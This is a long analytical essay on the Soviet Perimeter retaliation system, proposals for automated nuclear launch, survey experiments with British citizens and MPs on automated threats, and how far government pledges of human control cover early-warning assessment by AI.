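Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating after an attack had destroyed the leadership, often appears alongside Petrov in arguments against automating nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz, for example, cite Perimeter as a precedent for automated launch and the 1983 alarm as an example of how automation can fail. But satellite warnings did not trigger Perimeter, so the data that set off the alarm at Serpukhov-15 would not have caused it to launch anything.

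### How the system worked

So few people in the Soviet Union could order a nuclear launch that an attack on Moscow might have prevented any retaliation. Blair dates the search for a remedy to the 1970s in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993). Valery Yarynich, a missile officer whose later book Podvig draws on, was assigned to perfect Perimeter, which a column in West Hawaii Today (2012) calls a "troubled system, partially automatic". Perimeter went on combat duty in 1985.

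Blair describes a test of the system on 13 November 1984. His account is based on interviews with Russians who designed and operated it, and American officials confirmed key details. The General Staff sent a message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station near Moscow, which sent a launch order to a rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket took off and relayed the order by radio to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan, which then flew to a target area in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both launches, 40 minutes apart, and at first saw nothing remarkable in them.

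The first of these was a command rocket, which carries a launch order instead of a warhead. A nuclear attack would probably cut many ground cables and radio links, but a rocket high above the country could still signal the missile fields. According to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's 2001 book, the rockets would transmit the order and its codes for 20 to 50 minutes. Missiles in silos could then launch without their crews doing anything. Blair says the same of missiles on trucks.

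The 2001 book lists three conditions for retaliating without a direct order from the supreme commander:

1. The supreme commander has authorised it beforehand, probably at the same time as the preliminary command that readies the forces.
2. Detectors have registered nuclear explosions on the country's territory, from seismic signals and other effects.
3. The equipment has confirmed that contact with the supreme commander is lost.

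Schwartz and Horowitz say that the detectors also measured radiation and air pressure. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* summarises the sequence from Nicholas Thompson's Wired article. Once switched on, the system looked for signs of a nuclear explosion. If it found them, it checked the line to the General Staff. If the line still worked and no further signs of attack appeared for some time, probably 15 minutes to an hour, the system shut down. If the line was dead, authority to launch passed to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker.

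### How much the crew decided

Blair gives the people in the bunker a smaller role. In his account, a small team carries out "certain mechanical procedures" and the rest, including composing the launch order, is "totally automated". Podvig writes that outsiders do not know how much freedom the crew had, but that someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation before ordering a launch.

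The two accounts differ partly because they apply the name "Perimeter" to different things. Podvig uses it for the command rockets and treats the conditions as rules for a reserve command post. Blair and Thompson use it for the whole arrangement, including detectors, bunker and rockets. All three agree that a silo missile could launch automatically once a command rocket had sent the order, but they disagree about whether a person had to decide to launch the command rocket.

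The Soviet designers considered leaving that decision to the machine. In the original plan, as the 2001 book describes it, the leaders could activate the system at the first warning of an attack. If it then received no order to stop within a set time, it would launch the command rockets automatically. The leaders could cancel the launch if the warning proved false, and the retaliation would still go ahead if they were dead.

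The book says that, by all indications, the Soviet Union never deployed this version. The people who made the decision took into account the possibility that nobody would be able to stop the countdown. Podvig cites Soviet documents about a related idea from the 1980s to switch on an automatic mode during a "threatening period" and notify the adversary. They show that the idea had too little support among the leaders and that the system never operated that way.

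Podvig's account is better supported on this point because it rests partly on documents, while Blair's rests on interviews. The two accounts also differ less than they seem to, because a crew that has to carry out a procedure can still refuse, even if it has no formal say in the decision.

### What is known about it today

In 1993 Blair wrote that Russia kept Perimeter on alert at all times and was spending lavishly to modernise it. The 2001 book describes a more modest role, as a reserve communication channel whose rockets launch on a human order from the central command post or a reserve one. It adds that a very heavily protected command centre inside Yamantau Mountain may have been intended to guarantee launch, among other functions.

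In September, Thompson's *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) reported that the system was still armed, but also quoted Podvig calling it "just another cog in the machine". A month later, ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009) said only that, according to experts, it could still exist. Podvig's 2025 paper allows that today's command procedures may differ in some respects from the Soviet ones. Russia very probably still has command rockets, but it is much less certain whether it has changed the conditions or the crew's part in them.

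### The 1983 alarm tested against Perimeter's conditions

Perimeter was not yet in service when Petrov's computer reported five missiles, but we can suppose that it was and that everything else about the night was the same.

| Condition | On 26 September 1983 | What could meet it by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The leaders have authorised it | Not met: no account suggests they issued the preliminary command | A false alarm that they believed, or a severe crisis |
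| Detectors register nuclear explosions on Soviet soil | Not met: nothing exploded | Faulty detectors, or a nuclear accident |
| Contact with the leadership is lost | Not met: the command posts were in contact | Broken equipment, sabotage or a cyberattack |
| The bunker crew sends the order | Would not have arisen | A crew that trusts its instruments |

A satellite alarm is not one of the conditions, so it could affect the outcome only by persuading the leaders to switch the system on. If Petrov had confirmed the alarm and they had done so, the system would have checked for explosions and found none, because sunlight on a cloud does not shake the ground or raise radiation levels. Like a radar check, this check uses a different kind of physical evidence from the satellite's, but it comes much later.

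According to the 2001 book, however, the rejected automatic version needed only to be activated and to receive no order to stop. If frightened leaders had activated it because of the satellite warning Petrov received, and a cable or transmitter had then failed, it would have launched the Soviet missiles even though there had been no explosion anywhere. The designers seem to have recognized this danger.

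Some invented figures show how much the extra conditions matter. Let *p*, as before, be the chance that the leaders issue the preliminary command after a confirmed false alarm, and say it is 1 in 10. Say that in the following hour there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false explosion reading and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing contact, and that the crew would launch half the time. If the failures are unrelated, the chance of a mistaken launch is:

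1/10 × 1/10,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/2 = 1 in 200 million

With the automatic version, which leaves out the explosions and the crew, the probability is 1/10 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 10,000, which is 20,000 times as high.

### Errors that could have set it off

The figure of 1 in 200 million depends on the failures being unrelated, and they might not be. The most obvious common cause is a real nuclear explosion that is not part of an attack. If a Soviet warhead had exploded by accident near Moscow, the detectors would have correctly reported it, and the explosion might also have cut the lines to the General Staff. If contact were lost in half of the cases where the detectors reported an explosion, and the other figures stayed the same, the chance of a mistaken launch would rise to 1 in 400,000.

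Natural events could meet some of the conditions. A strong earthquake shakes seismic detectors and breaks cables, and a large meteor exploding in the air produces a pressure wave. Neither releases the radiation of a nuclear explosion, so a system that required all its detectors to be triggered should ignore both. The published accounts describe what the detectors measured but not how many had to be triggered.

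Someone could also break the connection deliberately. Schwartz and Horowitz describe war games by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in which many players who could exploit a cyber vulnerability in their opponent's nuclear command system did so during a crisis. Players might do this to prevent a launch, but the attack would make a launch more likely against a system like Perimeter, which treats silence from the capital as evidence that the leaders are dead.

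Soviet planners took unauthorised launches seriously. Podvig reports that their design criterion was that such a launch should be about as likely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. But this was only a target, and engineers who calculate such a small probability have to assume that they have thought of every way failures can coincide.

In the mid-1970s, according to Podvig's account of Yarynich's book, a technical fault further down the chain automatically sent the command centres of the missile forces an order to go on combat alert. Of about 30 centres, only one, at division level, put its unit on alert. The others recognised the order as a mistake and did not follow it. This was an order to raise readiness, and officers might be more or less likely to obey an order to launch. But command rockets are meant to bypass the officers who were able to doubt this false order.

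That leaves the crew in the bunker as the last human check, in a worse position than Petrov's. Petrov had operators watching a second picture and superiors on the telephone. The crew would receive authority only after losing contact with Moscow, so it could not ask the people best able to say whether the explosion was an accident. Soviet leaders might have chosen not to retaliate after a single explosion, but that choice would be much harder for a crew that knew only what its detectors showed.

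### The case for building one

Yarynich praised Perimeter to Thompson in 2009, saying it existed "to avoid a tragic mistake." It gave leaders an alternative to launching on an uncertain warning. If radar showed something ominous but ambiguous, they could switch Perimeter on and wait. If the signal turned out to be geese, the system would stand down. Thompson adds that it is far easier to confirm an explosion on your own soil than a launch on the other side of the world.

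A passage of the article quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* cites Yarynich and another Soviet source, Zheleznyakov, as saying that the system was a way for the Soviets to deter themselves. If retaliation was certain anyway, a general who argued for firing before the incoming missiles arrived would lose his best argument.

A leader who can wait for explosions before retaliating would depend less on the judgement of Petrov, or of any software that replaced him. On this reasoning, automating the last resort protects against errors in early warning. Critics who cite Petrov against every kind of automated retaliation have to answer this argument.

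How strong the case is depends on what the leaders would have done otherwise. The earlier formula for the chance that a confirmed false alarm leads to a launch was *p* × *q*, where *q* is the chance that the leaders, having readied their forces, fire before any warhead has landed. Perimeter should lower *q*, but it adds *r*, the chance that the system itself launches by mistake once switched on:

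*p* × (*q* + *r*)

The figures above for failures with a common cause give an *r* of 1 in 40,000, and *p* stays at 1 in 10. If Blair was right that frightened leaders were fairly likely to fire, *q* might have been 1 in 100 without Perimeter and 1 in 1,000 with it. Perimeter would then cut the chance of war from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000. If Podvig was right that *q* was already tiny, say 1 in 100,000, Perimeter would raise the chance of war from 1 in a million to 1 in 400,000, even if it reduced *q* to zero. The case for Perimeter is therefore stronger under the more alarming view of Soviet leaders.

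*p* might also rise. Leaders who think of switching the system on as a harmless precaution will do it more often, and each time they remove a safeguard. If *p* rose to 1 in 2, nearly half the benefit in the first example would be gone.

The United States dealt with the same problem by giving authority to people. Blair writes that American commanders could order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with the national authorities and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil, nearly the same conditions as Perimeter's. These arrangements existed from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s. Blair wanted the president to revoke them because he considered both countries' versions relics that somebody could trigger by mistake.

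### A proposal for an American Dead Hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, argued that Russian and Chinese modernisation was rapidly reducing the time American leaders had to respond to an attack. They said the United States might therefore need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence" (quoted by Schwartz and Horowitz). According to Field's summary in *Strangelove redux* (2019), they were worried about hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and AI used as a weapon.

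They repeated the proposal five years later in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks, citing China's growing arsenal, Russia's invasion of Ukraine and its nuclear threats, and North Korea's expanding nuclear arsenal. There they described it as a partial answer to the question of whether a president could make "a timely and accurate decision to retaliate" in the minutes after detecting a launch or an explosion.

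A system that waits for an explosion, like Perimeter, ensures retaliation if the president is dead, and Petrov's false alarm could not have triggered it. But it can't save missiles that are about to be destroyed in their silos. That would require a launch before impact, based on data from satellites and radars. Software would have to assess the warning, and if it made Oko's mistake, there might be no time for anyone to correct it. The complaint about shrinking warning time is mostly an argument for this kind of launch on warning, although the name "Dead Hand" suggests a system that waits for an explosion.

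Field, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, summed up the proposal as giving AI control over the launch button. In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) replied to the proposal in the journal that had published it. He acknowledged that America's adversaries were modernising their arsenals, but wrote in his subtitle that an American Dead Hand "should remain a dead issue".

Even specialists who are relatively optimistic that AI will help with nuclear stability do not endorse automated retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz quote two of them, Cox and Williams, as insisting on a "human in the loop" for any decision to use nuclear weapons, because accountable people must make the moral judgement.

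The need for automated retaliation is also less clear for the United States than for other countries. Horowitz and colleagues argue that the states most willing to accept risky automation will be those that doubt they could retaliate after an attack. The United States says it has no such doubt. If the worry is that nobody would be left to give the order, it could protect more successors and communication links without giving the decision to software. A smaller nuclear power that could lose both its leaders and its weapons in a few minutes has a stronger reason to consider automation.

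### Testing an automated threat on British MPs

Lowther and McGiffin want automation to deter an attack. Schwartz and Horowitz asked whether a state could also use it to get its way while attacking somebody else. Their idea comes from the game of chicken, in which two cars drive towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel has a good chance of winning, because the other driver knows that only he can prevent the crash. A leader who hands the launch decision to a computer might gain a similar advantage, because fear of nuclear war would not stop the computer from launching.

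Three survey experiments tested this. The first surveyed 800 British citizens in September 2023, the second about 1,060 in February 2024, and the third 117 members of the British Parliament in October 2024. All participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. This first warning does not mention nuclear weapons.

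Participants then read a version in which Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or another European country if NATO ignores the warning. In one form of this threat, people keep control of the launch. In the other, Russian AI launches automatically if early-warning systems detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. British and American intelligence confirm in both forms that Putin has given the order, and in the automated form that the system is on. The citizens read one form, and the MPs read both in random order.

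| Automated threat compared with human-controlled threat | First citizen sample | Second citizen sample | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry it out | 12.3 points higher | Significantly higher | 39.1% against 38.5%, not significant |
| Opposition to crossing Putin's red line | Higher: 20% strongly opposed, against 10.9% | Higher, but not significant | Higher: 3.0 against 2.8 on a 7-point scale |
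| Estimated chance of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher | Significantly higher for nearly all core results | 28.2% against 26.3%, not significant |

The researchers told participants in the first experiment that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. They dropped this wording from the other two experiments because a real system might have an override. This change partly explains why the effects were weaker in those experiments.

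The MPs' answers are the hardest to interpret. They thought a launch was about equally likely under either threat, but they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the red line when the threat was automated, a difference of ten or eleven people in a sample of 117. The difference on the 7-point scale has a *p*-value of about 0.04, apparently from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08. Reading both versions one after the other may also have led some MPs to think they were supposed to answer differently, although Schwartz and Horowitz cite research that found little sign of this in other experiments.

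They offer two explanations. MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge, and may have backed down to avoid the worst case. Or they may have thought it easier to explain to voters why they had given in to a machine. Neither explanation has been tested. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), written for a general audience, says that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down. That fits the citizens better than the MPs, who were more willing to back down but did not find the threats more credible.

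Whether a threat was explicitly nuclear had a more consistent effect than whether it was automated. In the first sample, 35 per cent thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon after the vague warning, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit nuclear threat. Support for crossing the red line fell from 54 to 45 per cent. Explicit threats also had a drawback for Russia, because they increased citizens' support for military spending and reduced their support for nuclear disarmament. Automating the threat did not significantly add to this drawback, so a leader who had already decided to make an explicit threat would have little reason on those grounds to keep a person in control.

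### Automating, and claiming to have automated

The results suggest that a government might gain something by automating its threats, though the gain looks small among officials. It might gain as much by falsely claiming to have automated them. Horowitz and colleagues noted in 2019 that states might *threaten* to automate their launch procedures to coerce others. A government that only pretended to automate would avoid the risk of an automated system launching by accident. Foreign governments would find the claim hard to disprove, because satellite images cannot show whether a person has to approve a launch.

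The experiments do not show that an unconfirmed claim would work, because participants learned that intelligence agencies had confirmed the order. MPs who had only Putin's word might have dismissed it. A successful bluff would also be dangerous, since an opponent who believed that a computer was in charge might attack its communications early.

The mere suspicion that a state has automated retaliation might be enough to deter an attack. RTVI, a Russian-language news outlet, summarises an article by the political scientist Nathan Orlando, who thinks that AI should not make launch decisions. He still expects attackers to be more cautious if they suspect that retaliation would be automatic, with no human to hesitate. If he is right, a state can get part of the benefit without building such a system, by not denying rumours that it has one.

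The Soviet Union built Perimeter in secret. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) takes its title from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which a doomsday machine fails to deter anyone because it is kept secret. That criticism applies only partly to Perimeter, because a system meant to calm a country's own generals works just as well if the enemy doesn't know about it.

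The imagined Russian system that the British participants read about also differs from Perimeter because it launches as soon as early-warning sensors report NATO missiles or aircraft, while Perimeter waited for nuclear explosions. A false detection like the one in 1983 would set it off, and nobody in Petrov's position could stop it.

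## What the episode supports in proposals for human control

Under most proposals that cite Petrov, governments would promise that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Petrov judged whether a warning was real, not whether to use the weapons. Several of the promises governments have made would allow software to make that judgment alone.

### What advocates ask for in Petrov's name

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI and nuclear weapons, gave Petrov its Future of Life Award in 2018, the year after he died. The institute presented him as having helped to avert a nuclear war, which is more than the evidence shows. But giving an award does not commit anyone to a policy, and Petrov would deserve one for good judgement under pressure even if the Soviet leadership would never have launched.

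In Small Wars Journal's *Command and Control and AI, Oh My!* (2025), Christopher Heatherly, a retired US Army officer, draws a rule from the Petrov episode. Under his "Petrov's Law", the final decision to take or preserve life must depend on the "uniquely human ability to rationalize, empathize, and understand the consequences". To show why, he imagines a Soviet warning system run by AI that accepts the false report and passes it to the General Staff. The officers there are too far from the system's daily work to notice the error, and the Soviet Union fires its whole arsenal.

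In this scenario people still make the final decision. The Soviet Union that Heatherly imagines obeys Petrov's Law and starts a nuclear war anyway.

Heatherly would allow AI as a "control tool", including for early-warning indications to units on the battlefield. If a military extended this to nuclear warning, the law named after Petrov would let software do his job. The episode fits much better with Heatherly's point that commanders who overrule an AI system's estimate need superiors who will back them. Without that backing, he fears, people will merely approve whatever percentages the machine produces. Petrov had to contradict a computer by telephone, and he believed that nobody would have blamed him for agreeing with it.

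Nathan Orlando's 2026 article in *Survival* has a similar mismatch. RTVI reports that Orlando thinks Petrov's superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch if he had reported the attack. Orlando concludes that AI can help with data analysis, intelligence and system reliability but must not make launch decisions. His examples include Petrov's alarm and the false alarm that the moonrise set off at the American radar in Greenland in 1960. In both cases, people corrected a mistaken reading of data, so the examples support keeping people in the analysis more directly than they support his rule about launches.

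Press articles often apply the episode to less similar cases. In September 2026 Arab News opened an article on military AI with Petrov, said that his defiance of protocol had prevented a retaliatory strike, and asked what would happen if an AI system were "calling the shots". Much of the article is about choosing targets in conventional wars, including with Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly produced vast target lists with only cursory human checks. Petrov is a fair example of a more than cursory check, but he controlled no weapons, while an officer who approves a target may kill people directly.

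Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear-security fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, makes the proposal that best matches what Petrov did. In *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Foreign Affairs, 2025), she argues that people should control early-warning systems as well as launches. She says AI tools that combine data should not replace the operators who report incoming missiles, and that confirming a warning should remain "only partially automated". She would limit AI in nuclear command to cybersecurity, business processes and simple tasks such as switching on backup power.

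Her rule about operators is stricter than Soviet practice in 1983, when the computer automatically sent the alarm up the chain of command. If only operators could report missiles, Petrov would have had the power to withhold the alarm, which popular accounts wrongly say he had. That power would have been useful on 26 September, but it would also let one mistaken officer withhold a real warning. Sending the alarm automatically with the officer's judgement attached avoids this risk but frightens more people.

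Dumbacher also warns that a deepfake, a convincing fake video or recording, could reach the president's phone and persuade him that an attack had begun. No warning officer could stop this, so she recommends other measures, such as training officials to doubt unverified material and allowing only verified data into national-security conference calls.

Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, raised a similar concern in July 2026 about work that precedes a decision. In the association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), he warns that the speed of AI may endanger human oversight of key decisions and the plans behind them. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, he adds that AI tools may distort the information leaders use and the choices they consider. Neither argument depends on whether the Soviet Union would have launched in 1983.

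### What governments have promised

The American promise dates from the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which the Biden administration published as part of its National Defense Strategy. Dumbacher summarises it as keeping a human "in the loop" for any decision to use nuclear weapons or stop using them. The review's wording is broader and covers all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions. France and Britain have adopted nearly the same words. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, trace the joint position to a document the three countries submitted in 2022 during a review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

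Assessing a warning is critical to informing a president, so this promise covers Petrov's task, but it does not define what the person in the loop must do. An officer who presses a key to forward a program's assessment is arguably in the loop, even if he has seen none of the data behind it. The promise is also only a policy, which a later administration can replace, and Dumbacher urged the Trump administration to reaffirm it.

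Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on a narrower statement in Lima in November 2024. According to BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024), the White House said they had affirmed the need for human control "over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The official Chinese summary included a similar line. The statement was the first of its kind between the two countries, but it does not cover warning systems or provide a way to check compliance.

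Congress put human control into law a month later, in the defence act for fiscal 2025. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* says that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" to use nuclear weapons. This principle covers what happens after a president has decided. The section also says that AI offers opportunities to strengthen "the security" of early-warning networks. That could mean only protecting them from hackers, but Encode, an advocacy group that helped to develop the section, reads it more broadly. In *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, it interprets the policy as allowing AI in early warning while people keep the decision to use the weapons. The section is a statement of policy and sets no penalties or inspections.

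The broadest text is UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which "demands" human control and oversight over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. It also urges nuclear-armed states to declare that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on using nuclear weapons. The resolution does not define these systems, but it probably covers warning assessment, since American doctrine counts monitoring for an attack among the functions of nuclear command. On a strict reading, it might even rule out the Soviet system of 1983, in which a computer's alarm could switch on the leaders' terminals before anyone had assessed the alarm.

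The General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it. The United States, Russia, France, Britain, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* lists China, India and Pakistan among the abstentions. Resolutions of this kind are not binding.

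A vote against the text does not show that a government wants to automate its warning system. France and Britain voted no, although their own policy already covers "informing" decisions. The best-known American explanation concerned a different resolution, on military AI in general. According to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025), the American delegation said that the general resolution risked starting towards "a global governance regime" for a critical technology. Russia's position is less clear, because the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists the United States, France, Britain and China as having promised human control over launches, but not Russia. Putin praised Petrov at Valdai, but his praise did not amount to such a promise.

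Diplomatic meetings in 2026 produced few commitments. The review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). In June, UN members held their first exchange on military AI under UN auspices, which Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) describes as informal.

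Donald Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen on 19 November, but only the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has given details. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he says that people should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, which might include assessing a warning. He then says that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which would not cover that assessment. The Chinese state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported only Xi's general remark that AI should remain "under human control". TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or be monitored.

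On the same day, Trump, Xi and Putin declared that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they set no date for the talks, and Putin said nobody would have to comply.

| Commitment | What people must control | Does it cover assessing a warning? |
|---|---|---|
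| US posture review, 2022 (France and Britain similar) | Actions critical to informing and executing the leader's decisions | Yes, but perhaps only as a formality |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| US defence act, fiscal 2025 | Carrying out the president's decisions | No |
| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Probably, but it is not binding |
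| Trump and Xi, 2026, in Bessent's account | "Any military decisions", or only major operations | Unclear |

### A system that keeps the promise and repeats the error

The narrower promises allow a warning system in which no person assesses anything. Suppose a country replaced the crew of its warning centre with a program, and sunlight then produced five bright spots in its satellite data.

1. The program classifies the spots as missile launches.
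2. It compares them with its other data and puts the chance of an attack at 97 per cent.
3. It sends this figure to the leader's terminal, with a list of possible responses.
4. The leader talks to advisers, who see the same figure, and decides whether to launch.
5. If the leader orders a launch, officers check the order and turn the keys.

A person makes the decision in step 4, which keeps the promise Biden and Xi made, and people carry it out in step 5, as the American defence act requires. But the system would break the 2022 American policy, and probably the UN resolution, because nobody takes part in steps 2 and 3. An officer who approved each message before it went out might satisfy the wording of the American policy, but he would add little protection if he had only the program's figure to judge by.

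The leader in this example has full authority but very little information. The radars have detected nothing because the missiles would still be below their horizon, but the 97 per cent figure doesn't show this. An adviser could ask about the radars, but the crew that would have known the answer is no longer there.

The narrower promises leave the leadership's decision (*b* in the earlier formula, *a* × *b*) to a person, but they don't limit *a*, the chance that the assessor confirms a false alarm. A program that confirms every false alarm could therefore replace the officer without breaking either promise.

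No government has announced such a system. But the commander of American nuclear forces said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to his command's mission and helped to interpret vast data streams. Kimball, who quotes him, does not say that these include missile warnings. The gap is therefore a weakness in the promises, with no evidence that anyone has yet exploited it.

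Other specialists think public debate has focused on the wrong danger. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that researchers and policymakers are so fixed on AI launching weapons that they neglect more realistic threats. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, worry that AI will overwhelm leaders with information and amplify their blind spots. A promise that a person will decide addresses neither problem, because that person is the one the system would mislead.

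Governments could close the gap by agreeing to keep humans involved in warning as well as in decisions to use nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests agreements on human involvement with early-warning systems, and that even the United States and China might share an interest in them. The Petrov episode suggests that such an agreement should require a trained person who can see the sensor data, judges each serious alarm before leaders treat it as confirmed, and has a direct line for reporting disagreement with the software. Petrov had most of this. Other countries would have to trust each government to comply, because an inspector can't easily tell from outside whether an officer is judging an alarm or only forwarding it. Still, even an unverified rule would give a country's own officers grounds to object when a commander wants to cut the crew.

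### Remedies that do not rely on an officer's doubt

Critics of the popular story, and some of its admirers, would rather change the conditions under which leaders receive a warning.

The episode strongly supports a rule that a second kind of sensor must confirm an alarm, because radar data could have contradicted the satellite alarm while the leaders still had time to decide. But the rule would also cause more real attacks to be missed. If a satellite and a radar each independently detect nine real attacks in ten, both will detect only 81 in 100. The rule also fails when one sensor cannot detect the attack, and a government whose satellites are failing will be tempted to drop it.

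**More decision time.** Dumbacher suggests requiring a period for intelligence professionals to validate the information behind a decision. She argues that the United States can put accuracy before speed because it could still retaliate after an attack. The episode supports her proposal, but it also shows that extra time helps only if new evidence arrives. Petrov called the alarm false after about five minutes. Waiting another ten minutes would not quite have given the radars time to detect anything, but waiting another 15 would have let them check at least the first reported launch.

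*Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (Texas National Security Review, 2026) also mentions the hope that AI itself will provide the time, but adds that more people expect AI to make nuclear crises less stable. Faster processing would have gained little time in 1983, because the radars could not detect a warhead until it rose above their horizon.

**Ending launch on warning** would mean that leaders never fire before a warhead has exploded, so no false alarm could lead directly to a launch, including one caused by sunlight, a faulty chip, a deepfake or an AI system's error. Using the same invented figures as before, suppose this change cuts *b* from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. Even with a program that confirms every false alarm, the risk of war would be 0.01 per cent per false alarm, compared with 0.4 per cent for the officer under the old policy.

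The episode is weaker evidence for a rule of waiting for nuclear explosions before retaliating than it seems. On Podvig's account, the Soviet Union already planned to wait. That plan may have helped prevent a launch that night, but the alarm never got far enough to test it. Frightened leaders might also abandon such a rule if they were still physically able to launch. Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel therefore wanted to take missiles off alert physically, so that nobody could launch them within minutes. A country that relies on land-based missiles would then be less able to launch them before an attack destroyed them, which matters less for a country with many missile submarines.

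**Shared warning data.** American officers knew on 26 September 1983 that their country had launched nothing, and a Soviet officer with access to their data could have learned this within minutes. He might have doubted the data, though, because a country that had attacked would try to send false data. If such attempts succeeded nine times in ten, data showing no launches would reduce the odds of an attack by only a tenth. Stationing officers from each country in the other's warning centre would make the data harder to fake.

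Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed in 2000 to open a joint centre in Moscow for exchanging warning data, but it never opened. Honest information must also reach the right people. Norway told Russia beforehand about a research rocket launch in 1995, but the notice did not reach the radar crew.

A smaller step may be more realistic for now. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. Neither measure gives one side the other's sensor data, but a working telephone line would let a leader ask about an alarm before responding to it.

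Of the four remedies, the episode most clearly supports requiring corroboration and allowing enough time for the second sensor to work. Shared data would probably have helped too, if the Soviet officers had trusted it. The case for ending launch on warning is strong, but it rests mainly on the number and variety of other false alarms and on what would happen if a leader believed one.

### Why advocates want a human check in any case

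Advocates of human control can accept all of these remedies and still want an officer on duty. With *b* at 1 in 10,000, an officer who confirms 40 per cent of false alarms still cuts the risk by three-fifths, from 0.01 to 0.004 per cent. The absolute gain is a hundred times smaller than under the old policy, but nuclear war would be so destructive that a country might reasonably pay a few salaries for that reduction.

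Somebody also has to interpret rules about sensors. During the American alarm of November 1979, people had to find out which instruments were showing real data rather than the simulated attack. A program that counted two displays as two confirmations could have treated that attack as corroborated. An engineer can program against this mistake once somebody has noticed it, but an officer may notice a mistake that nobody has foreseen.

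Keeping human warning officers is also easier for governments than setting up a joint warning centre. A country can do it without a treaty, even while its leaders argue about launch on warning. A joint centre needs a partner, and the one Clinton and Putin agreed on 26 years ago still does not exist.

This reply is convincing as long as the officer can independently assess the warning. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) reports concern that people who use AI to select targets lack the time and autonomy to assess its recommendations. A warning officer in the same position would slow the process and formally approve the result, but would add hardly any protection. Automation bias makes this problem more likely as the software improves.

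The advocates' reply therefore supports requiring more than a human in the loop. A government that accepts it has to train officers on realistic false alarms, show them the separate sensor readings, and protect those who report a doubt that turns out to be wrong. It also has to give officers enough time, so the human check depends partly on the same remedies that critics propose as alternatives to it.
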